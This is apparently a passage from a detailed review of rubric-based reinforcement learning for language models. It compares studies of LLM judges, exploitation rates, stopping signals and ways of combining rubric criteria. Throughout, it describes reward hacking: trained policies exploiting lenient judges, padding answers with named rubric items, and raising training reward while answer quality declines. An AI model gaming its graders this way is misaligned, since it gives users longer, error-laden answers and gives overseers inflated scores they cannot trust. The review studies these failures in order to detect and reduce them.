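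"Wrong" here means that the panel disagrees. To test the panel, the researchers used about 3,200 verdicts per domain that medical and science experts had made on answers from older GPT-4 models. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The expert labels confirm that GPT-4o-mini is the weaker judge, but they don't show that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, so either could be wrong when those two disagree.

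### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion *newly credited* if the training judge accepts it now but rejected it 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of the newly credited weight that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N^{(t)}J^{(t)}}{\sum w\,N^{(t)}}$$

The sums run over all prompts and criteria. *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise, and *w* is its weight.

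The verdicts in this example are invented, but the criteria are those of the bicarbonate question.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, step 100 | Judge, step 125 | Panel, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | 5 | met | met | all accept |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | not met | met | all accept |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | not met | met | all reject |
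| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | not met | met | two reject |

The last three criteria, with a total weight of 12, are newly credited. The panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. A majority vote would also have rejected the last criterion and raised the rate to 58%, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

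The reference reward counts a criterion as met only if all three judges on the panel accept it. The answer at step 125 therefore scores 10/17, or 0.59, while the training judge gives it 1.00.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Each configuration ran only once, so chance could explain some of the detail. But the contrast between the judges appeared in both domains, and the rise under the weak judge was about the same size for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts.

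The rise in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because some exploitation would appear even without any learning. Some verdicts change between checkpoints only because the policy samples a new answer, and borderline criteria, on which a judge is most likely to be wrong, probably change most often. The rate can rise because the policy runs out of correct improvements to make, but Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of wrong credits also increased.

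Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the reference reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned using the physicians' criteria, followed a similar course:

| Training judge | Start | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.293 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
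| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

Training with the weak judge helped for about the first 200 steps. After that, it made the policy slightly worse while the training reward kept rising. By the end, the policy had lost about a fifth of its best gain. (The paper says a quarter, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%.)

### Three ways to credit a criterion wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types, and a smaller model assigned each case to a type.

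The table shows an invented criterion for each type, for a patient with kidney disease who asks about taking ibuprofen.

| Type | Criterion | What the answer contains | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound criterion partly met | Tells the patient to stop ibuprofen and to have a kidney function test within a week. | "Stop taking ibuprofen," but nothing about a test | 36.0% |
| Unstated content credited | States that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys. | "Paracetamol would be a better choice for you" | 34.6% |
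| Loose topical matching | Names high potassium as a danger. | "Kidney disease can upset the balance of salts in your body" | 29.4% |

In the second row, the judge fills in the missing statement itself, because anyone who knows about ibuprofen can guess why the answer recommends something else. In the third row, the answer is on the right subject but doesn't make the required claim.

Compound criteria caused errors even though the grading instructions told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. Splitting compound criteria, as recommended earlier, should avoid most of these errors, but it doesn't help with the other two types, where the criterion may already be as simple as possible.

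The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the types reflect general limits of rubric judging rather than the flaws of one model. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 helped decide which cases were errors and then explained all of them, which could make the cases look more alike than they are.

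*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared frontier judges' verdicts with human reasoning and found similar kinds of mistakes. The judges counted partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, but also added requirements that weren't in the rubric, such as specific wording. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

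Two of these models are newer than those in the panel, and the tasks differ, but low overlap in the judges' errors would support the exploitation rate, since three judges that seldom make the same mistake will seldom all reject a criterion that the answer meets. The reference reward is less reliable because one overly strict judge is enough to withhold credit.

A weak judge's internal activations may also contain more information than its written verdicts. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear classifier to read verdicts from the activations of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. On science rubrics, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 against GPT-4o's labels, compared with 0.44 for the model's written verdicts. As a GRPO reward, the classifier raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to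 0.643. An eight-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long to judge. But the classifier was trained to imitate GPT-4o, so it presumably learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Computing the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every test answer at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalisation gap*. It measures how much a policy's answers depend on whether it can see the rubric. A policy that has learned the rubrics' criteria should write much the same answer either way.

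At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Compute each answer's average log-probability per token, with the rubric in view.
3. Compute the same average for the same answer, with only the prompt in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the answers.

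With *n* prompts and *K* answers to each, this is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\bigl(\ell^{\,\mathrm{prompt}}_{ij}-\ell^{\,\mathrm{rubric}}_{ij}\bigr)$$

The result is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are less likely without it. Its size estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it. For example, if the average log-probability is −0.7 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.5, and a typical token is only 61% as probable without the rubric. If the log-probability without the rubric later rises to −1.0, the gap narrows to −0.3 and the percentage rises to 74%.

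With the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened, while with the strong judge it kept narrowing to the end. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

Within each run, the gap and the reference reward had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that improve during training will correlate, so the match between their turning points is better evidence than the correlation.

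The gain from stopping on time was small, however. In the weak-judge medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was narrowest would have left reference reward at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The seven-billion-parameter policy had gained about 13 points from training, so even the worse choice kept most of the improvement.

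The gap could also narrow because the rubric-guided answers got worse and came to resemble the ordinary ones. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade the rubric-guided answers in the two weak-judge runs, and the scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the score of any checkpoint in that run without it. *RELAY* (2026), which trains a model to imitate its own rubric-guided answers, reports a similar difference, scoring 90.5 with the rubric and 40.4 without it.

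A narrowing gap means only that the policy's answers fit the rubric better. If the rubric is incomplete, the gap can narrow while quality falls, which may have happened in the strong-judge runs.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the final checkpoint from the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without a rubric.

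For the comparison without a rubric, each judge saw the two answers in both orders and rated them from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall:

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** | **−1.02** |

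All three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower overall. So the policy had learned to include more of what the rubrics listed, but other changes that came with this made its answers worse in the judges' view.

Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges without a rubric to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five dimensions, conciseness and relevance, also penalise extra material. That is a defensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that the rubrics encourage. No patients or doctors compared the answers, so nobody knows whether people would share the judges' preference.

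On HealthBench prompts, the preference for the untrained model was much weaker. Without a rubric, the panel preferred it on 57% of prompts, excluding ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

Overall quality declined less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one in medicine, and by 0.31 points instead of 1.65 in science. The comparison without a rubric therefore detects damage from judge errors as well as from gaps in the rubric. Judge errors alone can't explain the result in the strong medical run, because the panel, like the judge, preferred the trained model when it applied the rubrics.

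### Rewards for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the content of the rubrics. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 medical criteria from the 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%.

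| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
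| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Scores for safety disclaimers improved the most, and a policy can earn those points by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. But disclaimers count for little in the total score, and nearly half of the total gain came from specific claims, which are harder to produce without relevant knowledge.

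The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors, which would distort correlations pooled across prompts. On the same prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria had no such relationship with length.

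The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the presence-based criteria (−0.01). Longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. This may explain much of the fall in factual correctness, since the rating depends on the number of errors, and an answer with five or more gets the lowest mark. A patient who reads the longer answer encounters more false statements, but the policy's individual claims have not necessarily become less accurate.

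These correlations don't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline. The cause may instead be the weighted sum, which lets many small gains outweigh one serious error (see the next section). Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing their explanation by changing the weights or adding negative criteria, but they did not run these tests.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in a much simpler task. A program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A policy with four billion parameters explains the decision by citing the features responsible. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered.

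The full reward combines recall, the share of relevant features that the policy cites, with precision, the share of cited features that are relevant. A second version drops precision, so citing irrelevant features doesn't lower the reward. If three of ten features are relevant and the policy cites all ten, recall is 1 and precision is 0.3. The recall-only reward gives this explanation a perfect score, while F1, the usual combination of recall and precision, gives it 0.46.

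With the full reward, explanations on unseen programs improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. With the recall-only reward, their true score fell to 0.692 while the reward itself was 0.974. The average number of features cited during training rose from 6.1 to 7.4 even though the explanations got shorter, so monitoring length would not have revealed the padding. The recall-only reward also did damage in a second implementation. In this setting, dropping the penalty for irrelevant content was enough to cause padding, for which the medical study gave only suggestive evidence. However, an exact program computed the reward, rather than a language model applying a rubric.

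### A policy graded by its own starting model

Developers of the most capable models have no stronger judge to train against. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) studied using a model's own starting version as the judge. The policy, Qwen3-30B, wrote research plans, and a frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against ten criteria that another model had extracted from a published paper. The frozen copy also saw a reference solution, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

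An earlier release of this model marked far too many criteria as met in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges. Goel and colleagues also found that models of this size graded too leniently, so they made the grader list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including that it overlook no flaws and cost no more than necessary. The researchers penalised any plan over 750 words because plans had kept getting longer in early runs.

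The self-assigned score rose throughout training. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4, using the same rubrics, agreed with it at first but began to diverge at about step 120. Sonnet 4 also rated the plans as increasingly inefficient in cost and effort, while the copy rated them as increasingly efficient. Later plans contained superfluous detail that may have raised the copy's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the checkpoint from step 100.

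Twenty-five machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal. Mahmoud and colleagues had no test of this kind. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31 before training. Self-grading therefore produced real gains, at least up to the chosen checkpoint.

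The experts' detailed ratings resemble the medical results. They preferred the trained model in 77% of comparisons for meeting the requirements and 73% for soundness, but in only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility. Training again added content but reduced simplicity. The damage was smaller here, perhaps because of the word limit, the early stop and the guidelines against unnecessary complexity, but the studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered.

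Three frontier models also compared the plans without the extracted rubrics. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each preferred the trained model's plan. The researchers trained a separate policy for each field.

| Evaluator | Machine learning | New preprints in eight subjects | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 70.0 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 62.2 | 55.9 | 60.7 |
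| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.8 | 29.3 | 28.5 |

On the machine-learning plans, GPT-5's judgments matched the experts' majority preference 75% of the time and Claude's matched it 50% of the time. The experts were also far more generous than the models when grading individual criteria. When most experts considered a criterion met, each of the three models marked it as met in fewer than half of the cases. A person might therefore consider credit deserved even when a panel of frontier models does not, although the experts in Mahmoud and colleagues' test agreed more closely with the panel used there.

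In medicine and the other sciences, rubric scores from the three frontier models rose after training, yet Claude preferred the untrained model's plans about 70% of the time. Claude agreed poorly with the machine-learning experts, which is a reason to discount that preference, but no experts compared the plans in medicine or the other sciences.

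## Combining criteria into one score

A panel judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the content of the rubrics was the cause. The rule that combines verdicts into one score is another possible cause, because different rules can turn the same verdicts into quite different rewards.

In the bicarbonate example, Answer A contained a correct calculation but recommended a dangerous dose. Answer B recommended a safe dose and explained it, but left out the calculation.

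| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One overall rating from a judge who reads the whole rubric | up to the judge | up to the judge |
| Two groups that must each hold: dosing advice (9 points) and calculation (8 points) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| One group: all four criteria must hold | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum with a veto on a dangerous dose | 0 | 0.53 |

An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. With two groups, the scores here match those from a plain sum, because each answer meets one whole group and misses the other. With a single group, the answers tie at zero. A veto cancels all credit when the judge finds a specified fault. It is the only fixed rule in the table that clearly favours the safe answer.

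### Weighted sum or overall rating

Gunjal and colleagues compared the weighted sum, which they call explicit aggregation, with the overall rating, which they call implicit aggregation. GPT-4o wrote their medical rubrics and o3-mini their science rubrics. The instructions for writing rubrics asked for criteria that a non-expert could check without consulting anything else. They defined an essential criterion as one that an answer must meet to be valid, and an optional criterion as one that is nice to meet.

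The researchers trained policies on three other rewards for comparison:

- a direct rating from 1 to 10, for which the judge saw only the question and the answer
- a rating from 1 to 10 for which the judge also saw the reference answer
- a weighted sum over four general criteria, the same for every question (correct, complete, concise and useful)

The overall rating with a rubric worked best. Compared with the direct rating, it produced relative gains of up to 31% in the HealthBench score and up to 7% in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence because that test has an answer key. Training with the weighted sum also improved on the starting model, but Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle and are hard to tune. The four general criteria did poorly, like the fixed rubric in the peer-review study.

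To find out which part of the method helps, they trained further policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Overall rating, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
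| Overall rating, physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Overall rating, model-written rubric from a reference answer | **35.9** |

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by 0.3 points, which is too small a lead to support their claim that it was significantly better. Showing the judge a reference answer brought most of the improvement over direct rating, and turning the reference into a rubric added about four points. Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer worked about as well for training as those written by physicians.

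Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference. The policy scored 37.2% with the full rubric and 38.8% without the importance labels. It scored 34.9% with just the essential criteria, so the extra criteria helped. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. The researchers suspect that good pitfalls are hard for a model to write because it must predict which mistakes the policy will make.

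Rubrics also helped when weaker judges scored the policy during training, though unevenly. Replacing the direct rating with the rubric-guided one raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini, and only 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

### Why a sum favours the cheapest criteria

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting less important ones, which contradicts the definition of "essential". With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, an answer that misses an essential fact (1.0) can make up the full loss by meeting one important criterion (0.7) and one optional one (0.3) instead.

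*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this *compensation* and argues that it is a main cause of reward hacking in rubric training. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *i*. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward and its rate of change are

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

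Each point on a criterion adds a fixed amount to the total score, regardless of how hard the criterion is to meet or what else the answer contains. If an easy criterion and a hard one have equal weights, the policy gains the same reward for meeting either, but it can learn to meet the easy one with less training.

If the three criteria of a small rubric must hold together, the reward is 1 when the answer meets all three and 0 otherwise. Assuming that the policy meets or misses each criterion independently,

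$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p_1p_2p_3,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_1}=p_2p_3$$

The rate for the first criterion is now $p_2p_3$, so it depends on how often the answer meets the other two. That rate equals the whole product divided by $p_1$, so the criterion that the policy meets least often has the highest rate.

Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." The criteria and probabilities in this table are invented, and the weights are equal. The last two columns show how much the expected reward rises when the policy becomes 10 percentage points more likely to meet a criterion.

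| Criterion | Probability now | Gain under the sum | Gain under the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which signs mean the baby needs emergency care | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.018 |
| Reminds the parent to offer fluids | 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.012 |

When the scores are multiplied, progress on the emergency signs raises the reward three times as much as equal progress on taking the temperature. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, but it changes both gains by roughly the same factor, so the first gain stays larger.

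Multiplying can leave the policy with little to learn from. The expected reward in this example is only 0.108, so in 40% of groups of eight answers, every answer scores zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the policy met each of the other two criteria only 20% of the time, the gain from the emergency signs would drop to 0.004, compared with 0.033 under a sum. A product mainly rewards adding the last missing piece to a nearly complete answer, so it gives little help to a policy that gets most things wrong.

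With several groups, each group has the combined weight of its criteria, $W_k$. The reward adds up the groups that hold, and the gain from criterion *i* in group *k* becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

### ProRubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that uses two to five such groups per prompt. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts a rubric's 20 to 30 criteria into groups that correspond to stages of the task, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. During training, the judge returns one yes-or-no verdict per group.

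One prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four groups:

| Group | Weight | The group fails if, for example, the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless explanations |
| Expected examinations | 36 | omits CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

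Adding the group scores still lets an answer offset a failure in one group by passing the others. An answer that calls the accident non-urgent but passes the other three groups scores 174 of 233 points, or 0.75.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters, without a KL penalty and with three random seeds per reward. Doubao-mini, a small ByteDance model, judged the answers in training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro evaluated the results on two measures. *Coverage* is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the criteria in the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One example is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

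| Four-billion-parameter policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | **54.1** |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with all criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

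Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The policy trained on the sum answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both. In a repeat of the runs, scored on 300 prompts, appropriateness under the sum had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after the first 50 of 300 steps, while under ProRubric it was still 50.3.

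Every alternative to the sum did better on both measures, but none came close to the untrained model on appropriateness. Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the loss, and the overall rating and ProRubric each recovered 38%. The researchers point out that the untrained model scores high on appropriateness because it gives cautious answers, which miss most of the requirements for the case. The result is therefore a trade-off, but a poor one, since ProRubric's policy gained 8.4 points of coverage and lost 17.3 points of appropriateness.

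Gunjal and colleagues had already found that the overall rating worked best, and it needs no grouping or rewriting. It matched ProRubric at four billion parameters and scored slightly higher at eight billion, with 47.6 against 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the sum. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different model family, gave the small policies lower scores throughout. It gave ProRubric 20.3, the overall rating 21.6, the original criteria in groups 22.4, the sum 14.4 and the untrained model 33.7. In medicine, then, the evidence supports replacing the sum but doesn't support choosing ProRubric over the simpler alternatives.

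The evidence doesn't clearly favour strict conjunction either, since partial credit for each group worked about as well. Multiplying had the expected drawback when there was a single group. In about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight received the same reward, and coverage was lower.

### What the rewards pay for

The researchers also tested the rewards without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured, in hundredths, how each edit changed the reward.

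| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | Overall rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Adds a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Deletes the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrases the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Dropping a name into an answer raises the sum a lot and the other rewards much less, which supports the theory. But deleting the key advice lowers every reward only slightly, and grouping the original criteria lowers it no more than the sum does. This may be because the untrained model's answers probably fail most groups already, and under the group formula, losing another criterion from a failed group doesn't change the reward. At least before training, then, grouping removes the reward for padding but adds little penalty for leaving out the key advice.

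In the experiment, the judge read each group of criteria and gave one verdict on whether they all held, whereas the formula multiplies separate verdicts. Grouping therefore changed the judge's task as well as the arithmetic. A cleaner test would collect one verdict per criterion, then train one policy on the weighted sum of those verdicts and another on their products within groups.

### Length, KL penalty and weights

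The policy trained on the sum wrote answers four times as long as the untrained model's, but length doesn't seem to explain their lower appropriateness scores. Halving the limit on response length made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones and scored about ten points higher. In medicine, when both kinds of policy had to answer within 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer in 83% of the pairs it could decide.

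Changing the weights did not help. In one variant, the researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave criteria that required needless tests a weight of −1. Appropriateness was 25.3 in this variant. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weight, the critical ones would still have had well under half of the positive weight after the change. Each criterion also still adds a fixed amount to the score, so meeting the others can make up for missing a critical one.

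The KL penalty did help, by keeping the policy close to where it started:

| KL coefficient β | Sum: coverage | Sum: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only once learning stops. This is fairly accurate for the sum, although even at β = 0.04 coverage stayed 1.8 points above the untrained model's. It is too pessimistic about combining the penalty with ProRubric. At β = 0.01, that policy gained 3.9 points of coverage and lost 6.1 of appropriateness, a much smaller loss per point gained than in the main experiment. A developer who cares about both measures would probably prefer that run to the one without a penalty.

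The researchers also fine-tuned the same small model on RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, and it did better still on this test. Its appropriateness score was 66.3, higher than the untrained model's, and its overall HealthBench score was about equal to ProRubric's. It lost about five points on each of two multiple-choice tests, in medicine and science. Selecting answers by rubric score evidently didn't cause the harm that training against the sum did, though the fine-tuned model also had the advantage of ready-made answers to copy.

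### Science and writing

For other subjects, the researchers used a broader measure of appropriateness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked whether an answer put the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. Each subject had 200 prompts.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
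|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, changing how the same criteria were combined helped little. Grouping the criteria, asking for an overall rating, or rewriting the criteria one by one recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The science criteria require content such as a derivation, which a policy can't supply by naming a term. Adding such terms to answers left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The policy had to add real content to earn a higher reward, and it added more than the question required.

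The evidence is mixed on whether that made the science answers worse. The share that avoided unhelpful or repeated material fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share that dealt with the main request first rose by one point. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared whole answers, it picked the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna picked the untrained model's answer in 151 pairs and the trained model's in 15, and it called the rest ties or gave inconsistent verdicts.

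Writing improved under every reward tested, and nobody has explained why. The theory predicts some decline, because the writing rubrics also reward unrequested material. When the researchers added similar amounts of material within the text and at the end, its position made little difference. This is evidence against the suggestion that writing differs because its policies work new material into the text, while medical policies add it at the end. The rubrics also differ between subjects. Science rubrics average about 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the others have around 30, all positive. With only four subjects, the effect of the rubric can't be separated from that of the task.

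Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, where an answer should cover a research topic thoroughly, the small policy trained on the sum scored 62.9, and ProRubric's small policy scored 61.1.

### Bad arithmetic or missing penalties

Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that list what an answer should include but leave out most of the ways it can go wrong. On that view, a weighted sum would work if the rubric deducted points for padding, buried advice and false claims. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the criteria can stay as they are, since changing only how they are combined reduces the damage.

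The strongest support for this answer is the run that grouped the original criteria, which raised appropriateness by 8.9 points without changing their wording or adding penalties. The overall rating is weaker support because a judge that rates a whole answer can mark it down for faults that no criterion mentions. In the editing test, the judge deducted 4.5 hundredths for a needless test, although the rubric had no failure clause against one. The overall rating may work partly because the judge adds the missing penalties itself.

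The researchers also ran an experiment directly relevant to the omission view. They gave every rubric one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Its weight equalled the average weight of a ProRubric group.

| Appropriateness | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
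| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding one penalty criterion improved the sum by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping did, without reducing coverage. The gains from the two remedies largely add up, so aggregation still matters when the rubric includes a penalty. Missing penalties and aggregation therefore both appear to be part of the problem. Even with both remedies, the policy was still about ten points below the untrained model.

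The added criterion covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so part of its gain comes from training for the test. The researchers therefore don't count it as part of ProRubric. The training judge also applied it crudely, marking it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of those verdicts, it judged about half unwarranted. The training judge's verdicts depended much more on added detail than on missing advice. A more accurate judge might produce a larger gain from this criterion, but nobody has tested that.

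ProRubric combines the two remedies. Its failure clauses are added penalties, and removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds. In the car accident example, several of the clauses require more content, such as CT scans of both regions. Pitfalls in the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues can have the same defect. They instructed the model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate pitfall penalises an answer for leaving out the risks of overcorrection. Such a criterion is worded as a penalty but rewards the policy for adding content. That may be another reason removing the pitfalls made no difference in their ablation.

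### Vetoes and prerequisites

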